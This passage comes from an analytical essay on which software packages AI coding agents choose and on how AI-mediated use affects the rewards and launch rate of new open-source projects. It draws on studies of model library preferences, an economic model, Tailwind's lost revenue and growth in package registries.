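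A second experiment used AI coding tools running Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 to build 17 ordinary applications, such as a cinema booking system, with each of six combinations of frameworks. The experimenter wrote no code and only pasted error messages back into the chat. Django, Vue with Spring Boot, and React with Express usually produced a working application within one to three attempts. Svelte with FastAPI, and SolidJS with Actix, often took more than five attempts or never worked.

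Gu and colleagues ran further tests on specialised systems, such as a real-time chat platform. Mainstream combinations needed one or two rounds of correction, while niche ones needed five to ten. Popularity again doesn't fully explain the difference, because FastAPI has slightly more GitHub stars than Django in their figures.

In all of these tests, the prompt told the AI which language or frameworks to use. Gu and colleagues write that the models "disproportionately favored" Python and JavaScript solutions, but tests like these can only show which solutions worked, not which technology the AI would choose. They also describe a feedback loop in which AI works better with popular tools, developers therefore move to those tools, and the new code they publish goes into the next model's training data, but their experiments measure only the first of these steps.

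A new package could still lose users because of poor results. An agent might install the new date library, fail to get a test to pass, and replace it with the old one. Or a developer who asked for the new library by name might give up after a few error messages. In both cases the new library was chosen and then dropped, so better documentation might have been enough to keep the user.

AI models also seem to have become better at using unfamiliar tools. Willison (2026), in *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, writes that models certainly did worse with less common technology a couple of years earlier, but doubts that this still holds for the latest models in good coding agents. Willison gets excellent results with brand-new tools by telling the agent to read their built-in help text first. This is encouraging for developers who already know about a new tool, but it does less to help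 the tool reach developers who don't, because Willison's prompts name the tools.

### Older models with a free choice

To find out which packages models choose, researchers have to use prompts that don't name one. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models this way, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 525 Python tasks from a programming benchmark, excluding any that mentioned a library used in the benchmark's own solution, and asked each model to solve every task three times with an external library. They also asked for the initial code of five kinds of project, such as a web server or a database application, 100 times per model.

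They then compared heavily used packages with alternatives whose GitHub stars were growing faster:

| Job | Package used most (first release) | Share | Alternative (first release) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of data | pandas (2010) | 58% of tasks | Polars (2020) | None |
| Charts | Matplotlib (2011) | 57% of tasks | Plotly (2013) | One task |
| Web server | Flask (2010) | 88% of responses | FastAPI (2018) | 9% |
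| Distributed computing | Dask (2015) | 52% of responses | Ray (2016) | 16% |
| Distributed computing | Dask (2015) | 52% of responses | Celery (2009) | 0.4% |

Twist and colleagues conclude that models prefer older, well-established libraries, but the dates only partly support this. Models chose Dask far more often than Celery, which is six years older, and Ray is only a year younger than Dask. Polars and FastAPI are much younger than the packages models chose over them, but Polars was already four years old and FastAPI six by 2024, when the most recent of these models came out. A library released last spring has far less public code that uses it than either of them had, so models would probably choose it even less often, although the study didn't test any package that young.

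The averages also hide large differences between models. Five of the eight used Flask in every response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the more capable models in the group, used the newer FastAPI in 48 percent of its responses and Flask in 39 percent.

Temperature may explain part of the variation. The open-source models, with default temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7, mostly repeated the same core libraries, while the closed ones, with a default of 1, varied more. But two of the open-source models were also very small, so model size could also explain some of the difference.

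Each model used between 32 and 39 distinct libraries across the 525 tasks, and the benchmark's solutions use 34. Twist and colleagues see the models' low counts as a lack of diversity, given that more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025. But a model that copied the benchmark's solutions exactly would have used about as few.

Their result for NumPy, a library for numerical work, is better evidence of habit. The benchmark's solutions to 305 of the tasks don't use NumPy, but it still appeared in AI responses to 192 of those tasks. The prompt required an external library, which might have encouraged unnecessary imports, but the preferences were similar when Twist and colleagues varied how strict this requirement was.

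The libraries the models recommended also did not reliably match the ones they used. Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best libraries for each of the five projects, then compared the rankings with the libraries the models had used in their code. The correlation was statistically significant for only nine of the 40 combinations of model and project. A developer who asks a chatbot which web framework is best may therefore get a different answer from one who asks it to build the website, which is the usual request in vibe coding.

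Frequency in public code probably explains only part of these habits. The same models wrote 90 to 97 percent of their solutions in Python when the task left the language open, although Python makes up a much smaller share of the code on GitHub. Twist and colleagues suspect that AI companies favour Python when they assemble training data, or encourage it in later training. A company could bias models toward certain packages in the same way, intentionally or not.

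Latendresse and colleagues come closer to measuring the age of the packages that models choose. They gave six models, also from 2024, 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow. The typical package the models imported was nearly eight years old (95 months) and had about 7,000 GitHub stars. The median age was at least seven years for every model. But the questions date from 2018 to 2023, and a question from 2018 is often about a package that was already popular then. Without a comparison to the packages people used to answer the same questions, it is hard to know how much of the eight years comes from the models.

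### What agents import in existing projects

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examines real work instead of test prompts. It covers 26,760 pull requests that five agents, including Claude Code, Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, submitted to 1,832 GitHub projects. The agents imported 3,988 distinct external packages. They added new dependencies in only 345 requests, or 1.3 percent, but those requests contained 2,128 additions of 1,119 distinct packages. Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with the few dozen libraries in the earlier experiments, and suggest that agents choose more broadly because they can see the whole project.

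A team has usually chosen its packages before an agent works on the project. An agent that fixes a button in a React application imports React because the application already uses it. The total across 1,832 projects in four programming languages will therefore include packages that the teams had picked, most of them probably before they used an agent. Some of the packages counted as "external" may also be a project's own code. Microsoft's typescript-go is among the most imported packages in Go, which looks like a project importing itself.

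The new dependencies are more informative because the agent may have chosen them. But Twist and Zhang attribute much of their variety to a few requests that created whole projects and so added many packages at once. All 95 additions in TypeScript and JavaScript came from nine requests. Across the four languages, the most common additions were tools for testing and development.

The figure of 1.3 percent may also be too low. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, used the same collection of pull requests and counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents. About 24,000 of these (45 percent) were additions, more than eleven times as many as Twist and Zhang found. Singla and colleagues covered more languages and about a quarter more pull requests, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The two teams probably detected additions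 differently, so it is safer to say that agents add packages in a minority of pull requests than to rely on either count.

A diverse set of packages can still exclude newcomers. An agent that added a different ten-year-old package every time would get the highest possible diversity score without ever helping a new project, while an agent that always installed the new date library would help one and score very low. To test whether agents are open to new packages, researchers would need each package's release date and a list of the alternatives available at the time, and neither study of pull requests reports them.

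Agents' own defaults are easier to see when a project has no example to copy. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested this for coding patterns, such as how to name a field or handle an error, where two versions work equally well. Without an example in the project, agents never used the version the study designated as the alternative in five of the six decisions, and used it almost every time in the sixth. The study didn't test package choices, but if agents make those the same way, their defaults will matter most in new projects.

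### What agents choose in new projects

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, tested agents in that situation. In each of four new projects, they gave Claude Code up to 100 open-ended requests, such as adding a database or a login system, without naming any tool. They made each request three times with each of three Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Of the 2,430 responses, 2,073 contained a clear main choice.

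The researchers published the study through Amplifying, which sells tool makers advice on how to get agents to pick their products and so benefits if these choices seem important. They also used Claude Code itself to extract the choices from the responses. Many of the tools are commercial services, such as the payment processor Stripe, so only part of the study concerns open-source packages.

Some of Claude Code's choices were nearly unanimous. When it picked a set of ready-made interface components, it chose shadcn/ui 90 percent of the time. But it often passed over established packages. Redux, a long-standing tool for managing data in React applications, was never the main choice in 88 answers, while its lighter rival Zustand was the main choice in 57. For testing, Claude Code chose Vitest 101 times and the older Jest 7 times. Express, one of the best-known web frameworks for JavaScript,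 was never the main choice. An agent that simply chose the most common packages in years of public code would not have produced these results.

The largest shift was in packages that connect a JavaScript program to its database. Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, from 2019, in 79 percent of cases and Drizzle, from 2022, in the rest. Opus 4.5 chose Drizzle in 60 percent of cases, and Opus 4.6 chose it every time. The sample was small, with about 15 answers per model from a single project.

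Ong and Vikati suggest that more recent training data shaped these choices. But a follow-up by the same company, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, gives August 2025 as the cutoff for all three models, so a later cutoff can't explain why Opus 4.6 dropped Prisma. Later training could plausibly explain it, or more capable models may judge the packages differently. Drizzle may also be better for the job. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't separate a package's quality from how often it appears in the training data.

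The follow-up repeated the requests in June 2026 with two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. With Fable 5, Drizzle beat Prisma by 13 to 1. ARQ, a lightweight package for running Python jobs in the background, overtook the long-established Celery, and Better Auth, a login package that wasn't a leading choice in February, got five picks. ARQ also got only five picks, so a few different answers could have reversed its lead. Still, these models don't seem locked into the most popular packages of the past decade.

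These results are not enough to conclude that agents are open to new projects. In the February study, the list of shifts from older to newer tools includes nothing released after 2023. Some of the newer options are also features of frameworks that the test projects already used, such as the caching built into Next.js. Drizzle had been public for about four years by the time of the follow-up, long enough to have attracted human users, tutorials and plenty of public code. The results suggest that a package can overtake an incumbent once it is well known among developers, but they offer little evidence of how an unknown package becomes well known.

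### When the agent uses no package

The most common choice in both Amplifying studies was to write the feature from scratch. Custom code made up 12 percent of choices in the February study and 21 percent with Fable 5. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, a temporary store that saves a program from fetching the same data twice, but Fable 5 did in 57 percent of cases. Opus 4.8, which has the same cutoff as Fable 5, wrote custom code almost as often.

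This probably hurts newcomers more than established products, though it hurts both. All 16 of Fable 5's handwritten caches came with a note naming Redis, the established product, as the replacement if the application outgrew them. Overall, about a third of the custom solutions named a specific product to move to later. An established product that isn't chosen at first can therefore still be recommended for later, while a package the model didn't learn about in training won't appear in the note.

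A small open-source package that installs with a single command has an advantage over commercial rivals because an AI agent can add it without a person's help. In one case, Fable 5 wrote its own login system because the alternative, Supabase, required an account and access keys that only a person could create. But small packages are also the easiest to replace with a few dozen lines of new code.

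A later test gives similar results for the most popular packages. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, wrote 60 requests, one based on each of the ten most-downloaded packages in each of six software ecosystems. The requests didn't name the packages. They ran each request three times with Claude Opus 5.5 and three times with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Opus 5.5 never chose a rival package. It used the expected one in 146 of 180 runs and no package in the other 34. DeepSeek used the expected package in 139 runs and none in 40, and one run timed out. For npm, Opus 5.5 used no package in 21 of 30 runs.

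It is hard to tell whether this result shows a strong preference for established packages, because each request describes what a particular package is known for, such as heavy numerical work for NumPy, and some of the packages have no serious rival. A fairer test would use jobs that a new package and an established one can both do. Sharma and colleagues were studying a different question, whether agents install outdated versions, but those results are more useful here because they separate an agent's memory from what it looks up.

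### What looking things up can fix

Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29 percent of the runs in which it used the package, and DeepSeek did so in 39 percent. Much of this comes from GitHub Actions, a service for automating tests and releases, where both agents wrote version numbers from memory and the numbers were outdated in all 30 runs. Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to about 10 and 22 percent. The rates for npm and PyPI were zero, mainly because the agents used installation commands that fetch the latest version.

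Agents can thus get around their knowledge cutoff when a tool gives them current information. But to install a package, an agent has to name it. If the agent requests the old date library from npm, it gets the newest version of that library but doesn't learn that a better one came out last spring, so the lookup doesn't help the new library.

Current information doesn't always change an AI system's choice. In one run, DeepSeek found the latest version of a database connector, which had just switched to a new numbering scheme, but still installed an old version "for predictability". A human engineer might well have done the same, since a sudden change in numbering can signal changes that break existing code.

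Web search could help new packages more, because an agent can search by task without knowing a package's name. There seems to be no published test of whether agents that search choose newer packages than agents that rely on memory. Twist and colleagues cite research in which language models tended to include newer content in their answers, which would favour recent releases. But an agent that searches for the best library for handling dates may find the same popular comparison pages that people read. It also has to decide to search, and it has little reason to when a well-known package already does the job.

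### What people would have chosen

This leaves newcomers worse off than in the past only if people would have chosen differently, and people favour popular packages too. According to *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025), developers take heavy use as a sign that a package is stable and that others approve of it. Latendresse and colleagues summarise earlier research in which developers chose libraries largely ad hoc, based on past experience, expert advice and what they found online. Experience and expert advice tend to favour older packages.

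In one respect, AI may rely less on popularity than people do when choosing packages. *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* also finds that language models tend to recommend packages that are well documented or widely visible, which aren't always the ones developers use most. A new project can have good documentation from the first day, while thousands of dependents take time to acquire. But that documentation may not get into a model's training data or reach an agent while it works.

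Developers were never likely to use most new packages either. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* compared the PyPI catalogue on 24 and 30 April 2023 to find subjects for its experiment on stars, and identified 622 new packages with public code on GitHub. That is roughly a hundred a day for Python alone, before agents were writing packages in large numbers. No developer could have looked at more than a few of them. An agent that ignores nearly all new packages is therefore behaving much like a person, and any harm falls on the few packages that somebody would have noticed.

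A rough calculation from Singla and colleagues' figures gives an average of about 4.5 package additions per human pull request and 0.7 per agent pull request. If the gap is real, agents give all packages, new and old, fewer chances to be adopted. But Singla and colleagues warn that people and agents may have been doing different kinds of work, and a few human requests that set up whole projects could account for much of the difference.

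Current market share isn't a suitable benchmark for agents' choices. Redux has many users partly because developers adopted it years ago and have had no reason to replace it. Claude Code's preference for Zustand could look like openness to newer packages when compared with all existing React applications, but ordinary when compared with what people chose for new ones in 2026. The studies of Claude Code have no such comparison group, and Batikas's study, which has one, concerns a much earlier kind of tool.

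A better test would give developers and AI agents the same task on the same day, using a task for which a good package had been released within the past year, and record how often each group found that package. For now, the evidence that AI systems strongly prefer established packages comes mostly from models released in 2024 or earlier. The evidence that this preference has weakened comes from small samples and packages that were already several years old.

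Agents can also switch packages more abruptly than people do. A developer who has used Prisma for years has habits and old code to consider, and may stay with it long after something better appears. Claude Code went from mostly choosing Prisma to never choosing it within three models. A new package could therefore get almost no users from agents for several years and then a great many within a few months, if enough people have used it and written about it in the meantime.

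## What an AI agent's choice is worth to a new project

If agents start choosing a new package in large numbers, how much its maintainer gains depends on what these AI-mediated users are worth. The January model assumes they are worth nothing. Koren and colleagues describe how maintainers benefit from users through reputation and job opportunities, consulting work that begins with a visit to the documentation, and sales of extras such as a hosted version. An agent's install of a date library is unlikely to lead to a consulting contract or a sale. But the paper also counts downloads, along with stars and citations, as a source of reputation, and an agent's install adds to the download count just as a person's does. By the paper's own account, AI-mediated users may therefore be worth something, especially to a newcomer who has nothing to sell and mostly wants to be known.

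### Putting both channels in one formula

The paper's model has no biased selection, but one extra term is enough to show how selection and reward interact. Let x be how often agents pick a new package relative to its merit. At x = 1, they pick it as often as well-informed users would, and at x = 0.1, a tenth as often. As before, v is the share of users who go through an AI, and ρ, the vibe discount, is the fraction of their value that the maintainer loses. The maintainer's reward, as a fraction of what it would be if everybody used packages directly, is then:

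(1 − v) + (1 − ρ) × v × x

The first part comes from direct users and the second from those who go through an AI. At x = 1, the formula is the paper's own for a maintainer whose rewards all depend on use. The table shows the result when 70 percent of users go through an AI.

| Value of an AI-mediated user | Picked on merit (x = 1) | Picked half as often (x = 0.5) | Picked a tenth as often (x = 0.1) |
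|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ρ = 1) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Half a direct user (ρ = 0.5) | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Same as a direct user (ρ = 0) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

A project that agents ignore loses only the reward that being picked would have brought it. In the top row, the reward is the same however often agents pick the package. In the bottom row, being passed over reduces the reward from 1.00 to 0.37.

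The formula depends on ρ and x only through the product (1 − ρ) × x, so either problem reduces the maintainer's reward in the same way. A package that agents pick on merit, but whose AI-mediated users are worth a tenth of a direct user, also ends up at 0.37. A maintainer who sees the reward shrink can't tell from that alone which problem caused it, and fixing one does little good while the other remains.

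Koren and colleagues calculate how much each AI-mediated user would have to be worth to a project for new projects to keep launching at the old rate. In their worked example, lower building costs offset a fall in reward of only about 11 percent, so each AI-mediated user has to be worth at least 84 percent of a direct one. This figure applies to packages picked on merit. For a newcomer picked a tenth as often, each AI-mediated user would have to be worth more than eight direct users to keep the reward at the same level.

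### Tailwind's lost visitors and lost revenue

Tailwind CSS is the paper's main example of a package whose use has grown while its developers' rewards have shrunk. Its weekly npm downloads have risen steadily, while the number of Stack Overflow questions about it has fallen. Its creator, Adam Wathan, reported in January 2026 that traffic to the documentation was down about 40 percent from early 2023 and that revenue was down close to 80 percent.

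Tailwind's revenue fell much further than its traffic. If both figures start from the same date, Tailwind now earns about a third as much per visit as it used to, so fewer visits can't fully explain the drop. Perhaps the people who stopped visiting were the most likely to buy. AI may also compete with Tailwind's products, which are largely ready-made page components and templates, because a coding agent can write those on request. In that case, sales would have dropped even if every developer had kept reading the documentation, and a maintainer who sells something an agent can't generate, such as hosting, might lose much less.

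The estimated fall in entry depends on whether traffic or revenue is used to measure the lost reward. The paper's formula gives a 44 percent fall if the share of users lost to AI is set at 40 percent, the fall in traffic, and an 84 percent fall if it is set at 80 percent, the fall in revenue.

Tailwind is also one company with no comparison group, and it was already popular when its visitors began to leave. A date library released last spring has no paid product and hardly any traffic to lose. Tailwind's trouble could still discourage the library's developer by making success look less worthwhile.

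That matters more when a larger share of the total reward goes to a few big successes. Koren and colleagues use a Pareto exponent of 2 in their calibration, which means the top 1 percent of released packages earn 10 percent of the total reward. They estimate an exponent of 1.08 from the full sample of GitHub stars, which would give the top 1 percent about 70 percent. With an exponent of 2, most of a founder's expected reward comes from modest success, and Tailwind's experience is a poor guide to that. With an exponent of 1.08, most of the expected reward comes from the small chance of becoming the next Tailwind, so losing most of that prize would seriously deter founders.

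Josh Comeau, who sells web-development courses, faces a similar decision. Comeau told Learner that enrolments in this year's new course were a third of those for earlier launches. A course takes about two years to make, so one started now would come out in late 2027. Comeau said that current sales would still justify the work, but that it was hard to know whether they had hit bottom. A developer planning a large open-source project has to make the same kind of guess about an audience that may have moved to AI by the time the work is finished.

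### The questions that stopped coming

The strongest causal evidence that AI replaces engagement comes from Stack Overflow. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which compared the site with similar platforms whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was about 25 percent lower than the comparison implied it would have been otherwise. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that activity was already declining before ChatGPT, so a before-and-after count without this comparison would have overstated ChatGPT's effect.

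The study covers only the beginning of the site's collapse. It also concerns a chatbot that answered questions, at a time when people still mostly installed packages themselves.

Those missing questions are only fairly loosely linked to a maintainer's reward. Many Stack Overflow questions concern a programming language or a puzzling error message, and package maintainers lose nothing when those disappear. Even a question about a particular package isn't always welcome, because somebody has to answer it. *The Customer Is the Builder* treats the study as evidence about demand for shared answers, and the same caution seems right here. The study shows that many people will stop asking other people once an AI can answer, but not how much the people who used to receive the questions lost.

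The effect could even have been smaller for new packages at first. ChatGPT's training data in early 2023 covered popular libraries well but included nothing on libraries released after its cutoff, so anyone stuck on a new one still had a reason to ask a person. That reason is probably weaker now that agents can read documentation. People who still ask are also less likely to get a reply. Learner reports that Stack Overflow's response rate, once around 80 percent, has halved. This hurts new libraries more, because users of established ones can search years of answered questions.

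### More downloads, but from whom?

In the later experiment by Koren and colleagues, often-recommended packages gained downloads but not engagement. The experiment should be more informative because it covers many packages, but Learner gives no figures for either change, so the result can't be used to estimate ρ.

The direction of the experiment's result also doesn't necessarily show harm to maintainers. If a package with 1,000 downloads and 50 issues a week doubles its downloads while issues stay at 50, the extra installs bring the maintainer nothing, as the model assumes, but the maintainer is no worse off. The model predicts a loss because people who used to deal with the project stop doing so, which would push issues below 50. Tailwind's traffic did fall in this way. Learner's description of the experiment fits either a flat number of issues or a falling one.

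It is also unclear whether the recommendations caused the extra downloads. Models may recommend packages that were already growing and would have kept growing anyway. Ruling this out would require comparing them with packages that were growing equally fast but that the models rarely mentioned.

Most packages that coding models often recommend are already well known, so the result may not apply to new ones. People whose agent installs React have no reason to look it up. If the agent installs a date library they have never heard of, some of them might check who wrote it and whether it is safe, and the new maintainer wants those visits. Or they might never notice the name, which seems more likely the less they read of what the agent does. Researchers could test this by comparing packages released in the same month, some of which agents had begun to choose, and counting how many different people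 later visited each package's documentation or opened an issue.

Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a package. A server that tests a program may download all of its dependencies again every time somebody changes the code. Amplifying found that npm downloads of OpenAI's Codex usually ran at 0.8 to 1 million a day, jumped to between 13 and 46 million a day for one week in spring 2026, and then fell straight back. Amplifying attributes the jump to automated traffic around a release. Claude Code's npm downloads halved in late April because Anthropic had started recommending another way to install it.

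Even so, downloads of some packages have grown faster since coding agents arrived. *Data deep dive #1*, a post by Probabl, a company that works on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, examined 40 popular Python libraries for data science. Their downloads grew by about 2.4 percent a month before Claude Code's release and by more than 5.4 percent a month afterwards, which compounds to roughly 33 percent and 88 percent a year. Scikit-learn alone passed 2 billion downloads in a year. Probabl stresses that this is only a correlation, and all 40 libraries are established.

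If agents and automated tests produce much of this growth in downloads, engagement per download will fall even if no human user changes their behaviour. A falling ratio of issues to downloads therefore can't establish that AI-mediated users are worthless, because many of the downloads may have no user behind them. Automated downloads would also make download counts less impressive on a CV. An employer might once have been impressed by a new package with 50,000 downloads, but one who knows that agents install packages by the million may want evidence that people use it.

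For a few projects, AI may do maintainers more harm than good. Koren and colleagues restrict ρ to values between 0 and 1, so an AI-mediated user can't have negative value in their model. But they also report that about 20 percent of the security reports cURL received in 2025 were AI-generated slop. If each AI-mediated user reduced the maintainer's reward by a tenth of what a direct user adds, the reward in the example above would fall to 0.23. It would rise to 0.29 if agents then passed over the project nine times in ten.

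That probably describes few new projects. The people who sent AI-written reports to cURL were looking for flaws in a famous program that paid for them, and most didn't need to be users of it. Van Rossum suspects that many who submit low-effort changes to Python want to put "Python contributor" on their CV. Contributing to an unknown date library would add little to a CV.

### How being passed over can still hurt

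The formula assumes that agents' choices don't affect direct users. This is its weakest point, and it matters most when AI-mediated users are worth nothing, because then only direct users count.

Many people ask a chatbot which library to use, then read the documentation and install it themselves. In the model, they are direct users and bring the maintainer the full reward, but an AI picked the package. If half of all direct users choose this way and the AI recommends the newcomer a tenth as often as it deserves, the newcomer keeps 55 percent of its direct users. The selection channel would then cut the newcomer's remaining reward from 0.30 to about 0.17, even though ρ is 1.

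The size of this effect depends on what models recommend and how often people take the advice. Twist and colleagues found that the libraries models recommend often differ from those they use in code, so the libraries agents install aren't a reliable guide to the ones they recommend. A chatbot asked for a comparison might mention three or four libraries, which would give a new library a better chance than an agent that installs one.

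Existing experiments offer little support for the idea that download counts also steer direct users towards packages that agents have already made popular. In the experiment on GitHub stars described earlier, Shen, Sood and Weitzel also found that bought stars had no discernible effect on forks (copies of a project that people make to work on), pull requests or issues. In a second field experiment, they raised packages' download counts directly and detected no effect on later downloads or engagement.

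One package in the group that got no bought stars still had 580,519 downloads. It came from the organisation behind Salt, an established tool for managing servers, so the publisher's name or existing users may have contributed more to its downloads than any popularity count on its page. But the experiment's boost was small compared with what agents can produce. A package counted as treated once it had 20 stars, whereas agents could put an incumbent millions of downloads ahead of a newcomer. Shen and colleagues also warn that their findings may not hold for agentic coding. An agent told to pick a widely used package might trust the download count without questioning it.

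A new project can also need its users to report faults. The January model fixes a package's quality before release, but real packages improve because somebody reports what is broken. Some AI-mediated users will do that even if they never buy anything or add to the maintainer's reputation, and an agent can write the report for them. If one in a hundred such users reports a serious fault that they all run into, a maintainer with 300 of them has a 95 percent chance of hearing about it, while a maintainer with 30 has a 26 percent chance. An incumbent with thousands of users can lose nine-tenths of them and still learn of the fault, but a newcomer that loses the same share may leave it unfixed.

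The same arithmetic applies to finding people who will help run the project. Stenberg told Learner that cURL's volunteers come and go and that no one can know who will still be around tomorrow. cURL's website lists more than 3,000 contributors, so the project can survive losing some. A new project may have only one person besides its author who has ever read the code. If that person would have come to the project only after an agent installed the package and something went wrong, agents' choices matter to the project even though nearly all the users they bring contribute nothing to it.

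### Developers who don't need an audience

All of this assumes that people start projects because of what users will bring them. Koren told Learner that every developer wants their package to be popular, even if there isn't much money involved. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, instead divides developers into three groups: those who publish code to build a company or product, those who want to look like contributors, and those who want to make other developers' lives easier and expect nothing back. Bleasel argues that AI's threat to open source mostly concerns the first group, and notes that the scheduling company Cal.com closed its source code in April.

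This opinion piece doesn't estimate how large each group is. The second group, who want to look like contributors, also seems quite exposed to the reward channel because they need people to notice their contributions. Ruiz told Learner that AI had "obliterated" the social contract around contributions, because people can no longer assume that a contribution reflects its sender's knowledge. If employers come to think the same about whole projects, even a package with a large human following will earn its author less credit.

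People can also benefit from an audience without having started a project for that reason. The river-tracing tool helped Learner get a job, but Learner might have written it even if fewer people had been likely to see it. The model depends on developers anticipating the reward and building less when they expect less of it. Stories about careers that began with a successful project show only that the reward was real.

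There is better evidence on work done on an employer's time. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey's estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' labour. An employee paid to write a library doesn't depend on documentation visits for income. But the estimate covers all kinds of contribution, and a company has the strongest reason to spend staff time on packages it already uses. Much of the money may therefore go to maintaining established packages rather than launching new ones. Employers can also want human attention, for example to attract job applicants.

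The paper represents this kind of support as α (alpha), the share of a maintainer's reward that doesn't depend on whether people use the package directly or through an AI. In the worked example, if AI-mediated users bring nothing, α has to be at least 84 percent to keep entry at its old level. Koren and colleagues write that enterprise and foundation funding falls well short of that in many parts of open source. They may well be right, but they give no estimate of α. Their figure for large enterprises' share of spending on open-source services shows who buys the services, not where maintainers' rewards come from.

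The model leaves out developers who build for their own use or for pleasure. Under its assumptions, adding them changes the total number of new projects only if there are more of them than the available reward can support. The example had 1,000 projects before AI, and afterwards there is only enough reward to support 258. If 200 people build regardless of reward, the total is still 258, but only 58 of those projects come from developers who need a reward. If 500 people build regardless, the total falls by half instead of 74 percent, but nobody who needs a reward starts a project any more.

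The floor might rise over time, since AI makes it easier to build software for oneself. But maintaining published software for strangers is a separate commitment, with bug reports, requests for features the author will never use, and security problems to fix on a weekend. People who enjoy helping others may do this gladly, at least for a while. Others wrote the code because they needed it, which gives them little reason to keep it working for other people.

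## Whether fewer new projects are being launched

The reward and selection channels predict different things about new packages. In the paper's model, when only developers use AI, they build more projects but release the same number as before. When users also go through an AI, the numbers built and released both fall, by 74 and 70 percent respectively in the worked example. The selection channel predicts that new packages will get a smaller share of all use than they would if people did the choosing, but it doesn't imply any particular number of new packages.

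### A surge in publishing

Developers are publishing far more packages than before. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects that year. Developers added over 25,000 more in March 2026 alone, nearly double the figure for March 2025, according to an April update to *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026), an article from the AI company Answer.AI. On npm, *AI Has Taken Over Open Source* (Staltz, 2026) charts about 40,000 new packages a month in the second half of 2025 and about 100,000 a month by May 2026.

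Growth in new packages slowed after ChatGPT's release and then sped up. *The Customer Is the Builder* puts PyPI's average yearly growth in new packages at 26 percent before the release, 1 percent from then until January 2025, and 23 percent since. On crates.io, the Rust language's registry, the rates are 39, 19 and 123 percent. PyPI has only returned to about its old growth rate, while crates.io is growing much faster than before. Coding agents may not account for all of the rise on PyPI, because its timing is uncertain. Of the months the researchers tried as a turning point, August 2024 fitted best, half a year before the agents arrived.

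The number of people who could publish a project has also grown. GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024.

Neither of the paper's theorems predicts a rise in releases. In the model, the number of released packages depends only on the total reward and the cost of release, τ. If the total reward hadn't changed, the near-doubling on PyPI would mean that τ had fallen by about half. If the reward had fallen by 70 percent, as in the worked example, τ would have had to fall by about 85 percent. Agents might well save that much work on packaging and documentation, but τ also covers maintaining the package for years. Either maintenance now takes much less work too, or many of these publishers don't plan to do any.

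Other possible explanations are that many of the new publishers never wanted a reward, or that the reward fell too recently to put them off. The counts also can't show how many more packages would have been published if maintainers gained as much from people who use a package through AI as from those who use it directly.

### Published, but not necessarily shared

In the model, developers share a project only if they expect enough users to make sharing it worthwhile, but registry counts can include any upload, even experiments, near-copies and malware. The security company Sonatype found 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. That is more than three times PyPI's total of new projects for the year, although Sonatype's figure covers several registries. Such packages distort a count less if the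 registry deletes them before anyone counts them.

*PyPI packages are increasing rapidly*, a May 2026 post by the developer of a malware scanner, reports that weekly publications have risen 30 percent since 2025. The figure counts new versions, so a maintainer who releases often can raise it without starting a new project.

*The Customer Is the Builder* tries to screen out throwaway projects by counting a PyPI project only if it has a second release within 90 days, and a Rust package only if it has more than one version. Growth accelerated on these measures too, which suggests that one-off uploads don't fully explain the acceleration. The screens are crude, though, because an agent can publish a second version within minutes and a small package that works may never need one.

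Staltz uses a stricter filter and counts only npm packages with at least 100 weekly downloads. The number of these packages first appearing each month rose from about 3,000 in mid-2025 to more than 10,000 in 2026. Total new packages also increased greatly, but roughly 7 to 10 percent reached 100 weekly downloads in both periods, so a new package's chance of doing so did not noticeably fall. This does not show that new packages are finding users as often as before, because 100 downloads do not necessarily mean 100 users.

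The filter of 100 downloads a week probably doesn't exclude all packages that nobody uses. Staltz works for Socket, a security company that copies and analyses new packages within minutes of their release, and other scanners do much the same. If each of them downloads every new version, a package that publishes ten versions a week could get a good part of the way to 100 downloads with no users. Staltz also acknowledges that some packages may be faking their popularity. The filter also uses current downloads, so it leaves out older packages that once had 100 a week but have since declined, which makes recent months look better compared with earlier ones.

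A fixed download threshold also gets easier to reach when downloads rise across all packages. The estimates in *The Customer Is the Builder* imply that npm downloads grew by roughly a fifth a year before coding agents arrived and have roughly doubled each year since. Testing the selection channel's prediction would require comparing the current share of all downloads that goes to packages less than a year old with the same share in, say, 2021. Nobody seems to have published that data.

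Staltz has one example that fits the prediction. Google searches for React date pickers, the small calendars in web forms, have fallen by about 80 percent since 2024, while downloads of the established package react-datepicker have grown faster than ever. People seem to have stopped looking for alternatives. But Staltz doesn't compare the package's growth with that of newer date pickers, which may have grown just as fast.

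Other measures of success also have problems. Stars can be bought, and Shen and colleagues bought some for their experiment. Dependents, the other packages that rely on a package, are harder to fake, but most packages never get any. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied 2.44 million contributions to repositories that publish packages, counting everything one person did in one repository as a single contribution. Five years on, 63 percent of the contributions were to repositories whose packages had no dependents. The share of packages without dependents is probably higher, since a popular project has many contributors and is counted once for each.

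That figure covers only contributions with at least five years of history, so it describes work that began before coding agents existed. Registries full of packages that nobody builds on therefore predate those agents.

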